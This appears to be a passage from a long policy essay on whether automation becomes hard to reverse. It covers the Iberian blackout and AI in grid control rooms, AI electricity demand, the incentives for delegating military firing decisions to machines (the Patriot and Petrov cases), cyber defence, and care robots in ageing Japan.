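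At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits. Then large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Under Spanish rules they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. It lost another 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces in the next two seconds. The voltage rose again with each loss. By 12:33:24 the Iberian grid had collapsed.

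T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel could not establish why most of these plants disconnected, but that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. Some relays acted at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some acted instantly when a short delay might have let the spike pass. These settings protected individual generators at the expense of the grid. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers, worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers also unloads the lines, which tends to push the voltage up further. Other relays cut the lines to France and kept the collapse from spreading into the rest of Europe.

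Spain's grid operators were too slow at one crucial point because they switch shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage dip. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. This failure led the panel to recommend automatic switching. That is more automation, but a reactor that switches on above a set voltage doesn't need AI.

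Frequency can fall dangerously fast on a grid with little inertia, but this did not start the blackout, even though many people first blamed low inertia. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the finding from the panel's simulations that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also said that inertia had been above the recommended level that day, but this is weaker evidence because the company had an interest in saying so.

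Poor rules explain much of what went wrong. For many years, Spain had required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry. Red Eléctrica had noticed the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. Strategic Energy Europe dates the new rule to 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Some conventional plants also provided less voltage control than they should have, and Bialek (2026) notes that they faced no penalty.

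Restoring the power took much longer than losing it and depended on people. Operators drew electricity from France from 12:44 and from Morocco from 13:04, while several Spanish hydroelectric plants began starting up without outside power, known as a black start (ENTSO-E, 2025). The operators then tried to build small working areas and join them, but several attempts failed and they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. Solar and wind plants that they couldn't control made the small areas unstable, and telephones failed at some generators and local network companies. Portugal had its whole grid back by 00:22 and Spain by about 04:00. The panel wants realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, which would make the restoration plan a proper fallback.

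### AI in the control room

The panel's explanation of the blackout does not involve AI. AI is now entering control rooms, mostly to advise operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives operators recommendations in real time. EPRI (2026) offers a language-model tool that sorts alarms by urgency and answers plain-English questions about them. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Thirteen grid operators have partly developed and put to use software that finds better routes for power through the network, but NESO, Britain's grid operator, considers the technology to be at an early stage.

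Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has gone further with an AI tool that calculates how much reserve power the grid needs to correct an imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without human approval. Staff keep an overview of the process.

In 2020, German engineers defined six levels of autonomy for running a grid, from manual control to full automation. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* suggests a simpler distinction between software that can only read data and software that can also change something. The Fraunhofer research institute's control-room "agent" can only read data in its pilot projects, so by that distinction it is an assistant.

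How much people decide still depends mainly on how much time they have:

| Time available | Typical task | Who or what usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a second | Disconnect a faulty line | Relays with fixed settings |
| Seconds | Hold the frequency | Automatic controls in power stations and batteries |
| Minutes | Correct an imbalance, reroute power | Operators and conventional software, and AI in a few places |
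| Hours or days | Plan which power stations run | Markets and optimisation software, with operators able to step in |
| Years | Build lines, connect data centres | Companies, regulators and governments |

Even an AI system that only gives advice can weaken people's command if they follow advice they cannot check. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". New York State is auditing its utilities' use of AI and has cited a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. ENTSO-E (2025) has asked the European Commission for safeguards that keep AI in a supporting role, and for clear rules on who is liable for control-room tools.

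One operator's use of AI can also cause problems for other operators. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more operators adopted AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected actions of those that used it. Real operators in that position would have a reason to adopt AI even if they had not wanted it. However, the result comes from simulations, and operators could also agree on rules that make their actions easier to predict.

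### Electricity for AI

AI adds to the electricity demand that operators have to balance. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's demand. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and the agency expects their consumption to triple by 2030.

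Data centres still account for a modest part of the growth in electricity demand worldwide. Together they used 17% more electricity in 2025, a rise of about 70 TWh. Figures in IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) imply that world demand rose by about 830 TWh, so data centres accounted for roughly a twelfth of the growth. Even without AI, grids would have to grow to supply factories, air conditioners and electric cars.

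Better efficiency has not stopped AI's energy use from growing. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people have started using AI to make videos and carry out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. As with reservoirs and water use, it is hard to tell how much of the new demand these efficiency gains caused.

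AI data centres also make balancing harder, because their power use can repeatedly swing by more than half their capacity within a second. On a 50 Hz grid with a capacity of 50 gigawatts (GW) and an inertia constant (H) of 2 seconds, a 1 GW data centre that suddenly halved its use would push the frequency up by 0.125 Hz a second. Batteries can absorb such swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. AI therefore creates a need for more fast automation, but a battery controller can do this job without AI.

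Technology companies have begun securing power stations to meet their own demand. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that Google and Amazon have signed nuclear power deals. Microsoft plans to use power from Three Mile Island, where the owner is restarting a reactor that closed in 2019. Other developers, mostly in the United States, are turning to gas plants on their own sites. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of these plants may power data centres by 2030. To be reliable, such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating equipment than its demand alone requires. The plants could last for decades, adding to carbon lock-in even if demand for AI is lower than expected.

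The US government hopes AI can also relieve the strain it puts on the power grid. In July 2026 the Department of Energy announced 278 research projects, several of them on running the grid with AI. In Power Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says that AI models can finish studies for connecting a data centre in minutes instead of months or years. If he is right, more data centres could connect sooner, and the larger grid might be harder to plan without the models. This comes closest to the two-way dependence that Pendleton and colleagues warn about, but planners can still plan the grid without AI.

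### The Texas pause

A shortage of electricity can slow automation. Companies can open a data centre in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but power stations and transmission lines usually take longer. Developers also have to wait for transformers and gas turbines. The IEA therefore considers the fastest growth scenarios less likely in the near term, despite booming investment.

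On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered state regulators and ERCOT to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the Texas grid's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW.

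Many of those projects may never go ahead, but the state had little way to tell which. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, by Jacobs, reports that when the regulator asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, only 28 answered. Under the audit, developers cannot connect to the grid unless they disclose their financing, owners, power and water use, and plans to limit the effects on their neighbours.

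ERCOT then postponed a study to determine how much power the first group of projects could have. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised lenders to prepare for open-ended delays because nobody knew how long the audits would take. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, dismissed the order as "all hat and no cattle" and called for an enforceable law.

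The order also exempts data centres that generate their own power and stay off the grid. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* identifies private gas generators as the remaining workaround. The pause could move some projects from the grid to gas without reducing the electricity they use. However, turbines are scarce because orders rose by 70% in 2025.

Less than a year earlier, Abbott had called Texas the epicentre of AI in the United States. His order shows that a government can still refuse electricity to AI even when it badly wants the industry. But the order, like New York's moratorium, covers only new data centres, which nobody depends on yet.

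### Physics and policy

For physical reasons, a large grid has to respond to a sudden loss of supply within seconds, so a society cannot run one without automatic devices. A grid with less inertia needs faster devices.

Policy determines how often a grid gets close to those deadlines. Spain allowed the voltage on its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The rest of continental Europe generally limits the voltage to 420. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Much of that reserve would also have worked automatically, but the operators would not have needed to rescue the grid by hand in under a minute.

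Software can also give people more time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) proposes a method that checks whether the next event on a grid could trip its relays before the voltage controls respond. Such a warning could give an operator time to think and connect a reactor.

None of this requires AI to choose the actions. Swissgrid lists lower costs, better forecasts and less routine work as benefits of its tool. These are good reasons to use it, but not physical necessities. The case for AI may get stronger as grids become more complicated. Hamann says operators examine only a handful of scenarios out of what may be billions. AI could examine the rest, and a person could still give the order whenever there are minutes to spare.

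Some automated systems are therefore harder to give up than others. A grid company cannot do without its relays, but it could stop using AI to forecast demand if it paid for larger reserves and still had people who knew how to forecast without AI.

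## Does security competition remove people from decisions?

Physics sets the time available to respond to a fault on a power grid, but in a war the enemy sets it and gains by making it shorter. If one side's officers take 30 seconds to approve each shot and the other side's machines fire after two, the slower side may lose its weapons before it can use them. So each side has a reason to delegate firing decisions to machines, and countries with shrinking armies have another. Once both sides have delegated, neither is faster, and a software fault on either side could start a battle nobody wanted.

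American military planners already think competition may require removing people from some decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. A person now starts each action, but the planners foresee systems in which AI starts actions and a person monitors them. They write that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

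### The delegation game

A simple game between two countries makes the argument more exact. Each country either keeps a person in the decision or delegates it to a machine. If both keep a person, each gets a payoff of 3. A country that is faster than its rival gains *g*, and the slower one loses *l*. Each country that delegates also makes an accidental war more likely, which lowers both countries' payoffs by *a*.

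A country that delegates alone therefore gets 3 + g − a, and its slower rival gets 3 − l − a. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each gets 3 − 2a. The table sets a at 1 and l at 2, and changes only g:

| Who delegates | Country's payoff if g = 2 | Country's payoff if g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country | 4 | 2 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When g is 2, delegating leaves the country 1 better off whatever the rival does. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries delegate and end up with 1 each, although each could have had 3 if neither had delegated.

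When g is 0, being faster brings no gain, perhaps because the other side could still retaliate. A country whose rival keeps a person now gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by delegating, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual delegation is stable too, since a country that keeps a person while its rival delegates gets 0. A country should therefore keep a person if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above (l − a) / (l − g), which is one half here. If accidents reduce the payoff by 1.5 instead of 1, that threshold falls to one quarter.

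The political scientist Robert Jervis compared these two kinds of game in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that countries find restraint easier when defence is stronger than attack, and when they can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. For delegation, we need to know how much a side gains from speed, how badly a slower side suffers, how often machines make disastrous mistakes, and whether each side can see what the other has done.

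Verifying that a weapon requires human approval is especially difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Secrecy makes verification even harder. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon, when asked how it reviews autonomous weapons, said it could not comment on any particular system.

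Restraint can also last in the first game if the game is repeated. If a country delegates and its rival responds by delegating from then on, the country gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. This leaves it worse off if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. But the rival has to notice the delegation, and the first round must not decide the war.

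Automation can occasionally give people more time to decide. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system meant to let a few officers in a deep bunker order retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch at the first warning, because they would not lose the ability to strike back by waiting. In the game's terms, Perimeter reduced l, but it also created new ways for a terrible accident to happen.

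### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Decades before modern AI, missile defence left people little time to make decisions. A ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 90 kilometres in a minute, and several may arrive together. The designers of the American Patriot system therefore gave it an automatic mode, in which it chooses targets and fires unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the plane's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working. The battery also lacked its usual link to headquarters. Its crew had about a minute to decide and had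 been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the battery's crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as it changed course.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the episode in *Army of None* (2018). The operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered them to make the launchers ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

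The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles and so many friendly flights, even a very reliable classifier is dangerous. If it mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would misidentify about two. The board recommended involving operators more.

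White's killing fits the common fear of a machine that fires without an order. People did approve the shot at the Tornado, but they had little time and almost no information except what the machine gave them.

People can also fail when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members believed the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it as climbing. Fear and a short deadline had distorted their judgement, so involving a person in the decision offers less protection when there is almost no time to think.

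### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov had slightly more time. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

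His reasoning makes sense as a matter of probability. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Then about 99 alarms in 100 would be false, even if the system never missed a real attack. The Patriot crews' training, by contrast, prepared them to treat an alarm as true.

Some accounts probably overstate Petrov's role by crediting him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn, and a report of a real attack would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide. His doubt mattered because he had a second source of evidence and enough time to consult it. A machine could have applied the same rule only if its designers had anticipated the fault,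 which they had overlooked.

### Cyber defence in 2026

In cyber defence, attackers use AI whatever defenders do, so defenders who limit their own use won't get attackers to do the same. Whether defenders automate depends on whether slow responses would do more damage than automated mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures their cyber ability by the length of the tasks they can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would take. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. Models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that newer models were ahead of the earlier trend. Most of these tests use simulated settings, where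 models may not face active defenders, so they don't show that attacks on real organisations have grown at the same rate.

Some developers have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and offered it to several large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws and that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic made this count soon after it began reporting the flaws, so the share would have been low in any case. But people still have to check each report, write or approve a repair and get it to users, and AI had sped up these steps much less than the search for flaws.

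In many cases, people were already too slow to repair security flaws. The security firm Mandiant calculated that attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2023, down from 63 in 2018 and 2019. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that owners had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it examined in devices that connect organisations to the internet, and took a median of 32 days to do so. The five-day and 32-day figures cover different sets of flaws, but the gap between them is wide.

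AI can both find flaws and write repairs. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. But writing the repair is only part of the delay. Suppose the 32 days consist of 4 to write the repair, 10 to test it and 18 to install it everywhere. Even if AI writes the repair instantly, 28 days remain, so automating that step increases the need to automate the others. Defenders who want to beat a five-day attack have to automate testing and installation too, and those are the steps where people can still reject a repair.

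Skipping those checks is risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update meant to help detect new attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew it in little more than an hour, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

A company can limit such accidents by sending each update to 1% of its machines first and stopping the rollout if those machines fail. This delays the update by hours instead of weeks, and people can still stop the process without having to approve every step. The Pentagon is more cautious about its own software. Since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any change AI makes to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software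 Development*. For now, defenders need machines to find flaws quickly and often to repair them quickly, but they can still decide which repairs may go out without a person's approval.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the directive, told reporters that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

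In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for faster adoption of AI and requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

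The memorandum is also meant to prevent companies from disabling or substantially changing, without the government's approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. It followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on any use it considered lawful.

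In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memo separately. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy and approves of its emphasis on responsible commanders, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, writes that the government relies on AI it did not design, cannot replicate and "cannot easily walk away from". Contracts that forbid a company to switch off its product protect the government's command from interference by the company, but do not make the government less dependent on the product.

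Congress may go further. In June a Senate committee approved draft rules requiring that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). But the Pentagon's testing office, which would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds. The defence bill containing these rules had not become law by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

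The Pentagon is building an organisation around autonomous weapons. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Further steps followed in December (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command would bring budgets, careers and training, which Hughes thought gave a technical system its momentum.

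International talks have moved more slowly. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they left open whether it would be binding, although 163 states had supported a call for negotiations a month earlier. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating limits on machines that kill without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any member can block a decision, so the countries with the most to gain from speed can veto rules that would restrain them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names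 the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

### Nuclear weapons

Rivals have agreed more easily about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The Senate's draft would also forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The delegation game helps explain the difference. A country that launches nuclear missiles faster gains little if its enemy can still retaliate from submarines, so g is small. An accident could kill millions of people, so a is enormous. With drones, speed may win a battle, and a single mistake usually does far less harm.

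The 2024 statement is still a limited restraint because it is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still interpret satellite warnings or suggest targets. Liang points out that the Senate draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that one senator had proposed separately. A president with ten minutes to act and only an AI system's summary to go on would satisfy the statement, but would be in a position closer to that of the crew that shot down the Tornado than to Petrov's.

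### Approval and command

People who approve an automated system's decisions have little command over it unless they have time, independent information and real freedom to refuse. If an operator supervises 50 drones and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the operator has an average of 12 seconds per decision. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system recommended in Gaza. If he was right, people approved every strike but had very little control over them. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

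The Senate draft would secure the technical means to intervene, but Liang's summary of it includes no minimum time for a decision. New rules for approving anti-drone systems, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, make it easier to approve a request than to reject it. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days, and commanders have to weigh the risk of delay. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. These rules cover permission to use equipment, not individual shots, and people can die when approval is slow.

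It is also unclear which machine a person has to control. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026) proposes that the definition include both the drone that strikes targets and the software that combines sensor data and selects them. If the definition covered only the drone, a person could control the trigger while software made most of the decision.

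Commanders can keep command of a weapon without approving every shot if they set limits beforehand. They can restrict it to one area, one hour and one kind of target, and require it to stop when it loses contact. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would have spared the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in the 2003 Iraq war, because the system mistook the plane for an anti-radiation missile. The same limit might not have saved Nathan White, a US Navy pilot killed by a Patriot in that war, because his plane appeared to the operators as a ballistic missile.

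Armies could test how much control their operators have by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many the operators reject. Publishing the results would also help reduce the competitive pressure to delegate decisions to machines, since a rival has little reason to hold back if it cannot see that others are doing so.

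## Do ageing populations make automation hard to reverse?

Countries with ageing populations automate because they are short of workers. A factory can order a robot this year, but a higher birth rate would take about two decades to supply more workers. Automation could become very hard to reverse if employers stop training people, or if pensions come to rely on what the machines produce.

### How fast populations are ageing

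The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 people of working age. OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, from the organisation of mostly rich countries, counts ages 20 to 64 as working age and gives these figures, which come from United Nations projections:

| Country | 2024 | 2054 | 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 54.9 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| South Korea | 29.3 | 84.5 | 122.0 |
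| China | 23.1 | 64.2 | 115.9 |
| Italy | 42.0 | 76.6 | 80.2 |

South Korea now has more than three people of working age for each older person, but is projected to have fewer than one by 2084. In Japan and Italy, the number of older people per working-age person is projected to barely rise after 2054, so the pressure from ageing would level off but not ease.

The ratio is a rough measure, since many people over 65 work and many younger adults don't. The projections are also uncertain. For Italy in 2050, the European Union's statistical office expects a ratio 10 points lower than the United Nations does. Forecasters have repeatedly expected too many births. OECD's *Recent pension reforms* shows that in 1994 they expected women in OECD countries to have an average of 2.01 children by 2025, but the latest estimate is 1.46. Most people who will be working in 2045 have already been born, so the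 figures for the next two decades depend much less on birth forecasts than the figures for 2084 do.

### From scarce workers to robots

Employers compare what a worker and a machine cost for the same output. If a worker earns 20 euros an hour and makes ten parts in that time, each part costs 2 euros in wages, so a machine that makes them for 2.20 euros each is more expensive. Once a shortage of workers pushes the wage above 22 euros, the machine is cheaper. More firms will then want such machines, which gives inventors more reason to design them.

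Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested this idea with data on industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They argue that people up to 55 do most of the manual work in factories, so they measured ageing as the expected change, between 1990 and 2025, in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. The expected rise was about 20 percentage points larger in Germany than in the United States. They estimate that a difference of this size leads to about three more robots per thousand industrial workers over the study period, which is half the actual gap in robot adoption between the two countries.

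Differences in ageing alone account for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. This does not by itself show that ageing caused adoption, because the effect could run the other way, for example if countries with many robots attracted fewer young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption could not have affected. The estimated effect hardly changed. Ageing countries also did not import more computers or hand-operated machine tools, which suggests that they wanted machines to replace manual workers, not just more equipment.

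Past birth rates may still be related to robot adoption in other ways, such as through schooling or women's employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for both, but with 60 countries they could not adjust for everything. They left out Japan because its method of counting robots had changed. Once they accounted for workers' ages, the old-age dependency ratio had no significant effect, so South Korea's projected ratio of 122 doesn't predict how many robots it will buy.

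This evidence explains why firms adopt robots, but it does not show that adopting them makes automation harder to reverse. In the Dutch peatlands, better pumps made the ground sink faster, which increased the need for pumping. Robots do not make a population older, and each one slightly eases the labour shortage, which is a balancing feedback. A weaker effect works in the other direction, because ageing countries also develop and export more automation technology, which lets firms elsewhere buy better machines even if they have plenty of workers.

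### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care work is harder to automate than factory work, and employers cannot move it abroad. The Japanese government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. *Robots and the future of elderly care*, a consultancy article (Tong, 2025), reports 4.25 care jobs for every applicant in December 2024.

Japan's 2015 robot strategy aimed to increase the share of people who want to use robots when they provide care from 60% to 80%. Prefectures, Japan's regional governments, also began to subsidise robots, usually paying half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had such a scheme.

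*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses these subsidies to estimate how robots affected staffing in 857 homes surveyed in 2017. Homes that buy robots may already differ from other homes, perhaps because they have better managers or more trouble finding staff. But each prefecture decides how many robots it plans to subsidise, so these plans make some homes more likely than others to buy robots for reasons that have little to do with the homes themselves. About a quarter of the homes had a robot, most often a monitor that reports when a resident leaves the bed or falls.

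They estimate that robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. All the increase was in staff on flexible contracts, who are often part-time. Homes with robots were also less likely to have trouble keeping staff. In an earlier version, Eggleston and colleagues found that robots also lowered regular nurses' monthly wages, and suggested that the nurses' work had become lighter.

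The survey did not record hours, so a home that replaced ten full-time workers with twenty half-time ones would appear to have added staff. The estimates also seem too large. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people, which is a large effect for a few bed monitors. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff than homes without them. It is more plausible that robots did not reduce employment than that they raised it as much as estimated.

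The evidence on the quality of care is mostly favourable. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure sores and that staff restrained them less often. But they also found more falls in homes with robots that help residents move around. These are correlations, and better-run homes may buy more robots.

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at a care home with 80 residents that was trying out the robots Hug, which lifts people, Paro, a furry seal that responds to touch, and Pepper, a humanoid that leads exercises. He concluded that the robots gave the staff more tasks, made some of their work less skilled and raised costs. He told Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that staff had to clean, store, update and move the machines. More than 80% of the care workers reported back pain, yet they rejected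 Hug, which one said moved residents "like a piece of luggage". They did so partly because they wanted to care for people with their own hands.

Anne Allison's review of Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) reports that each trial lasted six weeks and that the director then decided against all three robots. The home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to clean the floors. Wright also heard from other homes that people had largely stopped using their care robots within a few months.

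Wright's findings and the survey results conflict less than they seem to. If robots create work, a home needs more staff, so a rise in staff does not show that robots saved labour. The devices also differed. Wright watched a lifting machine and two robots meant to entertain or comfort people, while the most common robot in the survey was a monitor, which may well make night shifts less tiring.

On either account, a home that removed its robots would not suddenly need many more workers, although it might find it harder to keep those it had. Japanese nursing homes therefore did not depend much on robots when these researchers studied them. That probably hasn't changed for the most personal tasks. Asia Times (2026) reports that robots are still a long way from feeding and washing people as human carers do, and that devices for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring are the most likely to spread.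 Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a Pepper robot leading an exercise class while a human handler beside it made the same movements. Pepper's manufacturer has discontinued it, so the home cannot count on repairs, but it would lose very little if the robot stopped working.

### Births, training and pensions

A country cannot quickly replace its missing workers by raising the birth rate. Replacing the parents' generation takes about 2.1 children per woman, so at a rate of 1.46 each generation is roughly 30% smaller than the one before. The OECD thinks family policies are unlikely to bring fertility close to 2.1 again. A baby boom would make the shortage worse at first, because some parents would work less while their children were small.

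Immigration can bring in adults much sooner, and employers seem to treat it as an alternative to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study in which American farms that lost access to temporary Mexican workers bought mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that machines could handle more easily. Another study found that metalworking plants automated more in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. It is less clear that immigration reverses automation, because a farm that has bought a harvester and changed its crop has little reason to change back when workers return.

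Limited training capacity could turn a temporary shortage of workers into a lasting one. In a hypothetical trade with 100,000 workers who each stay for 40 years, 2,500 leave and 2,500 join every year. If training stops for ten years, the trade loses 25,000 workers. If its schools can then train at most 4,000 a year, it grows by at most 1,500 a year and needs almost 17 years to recover.

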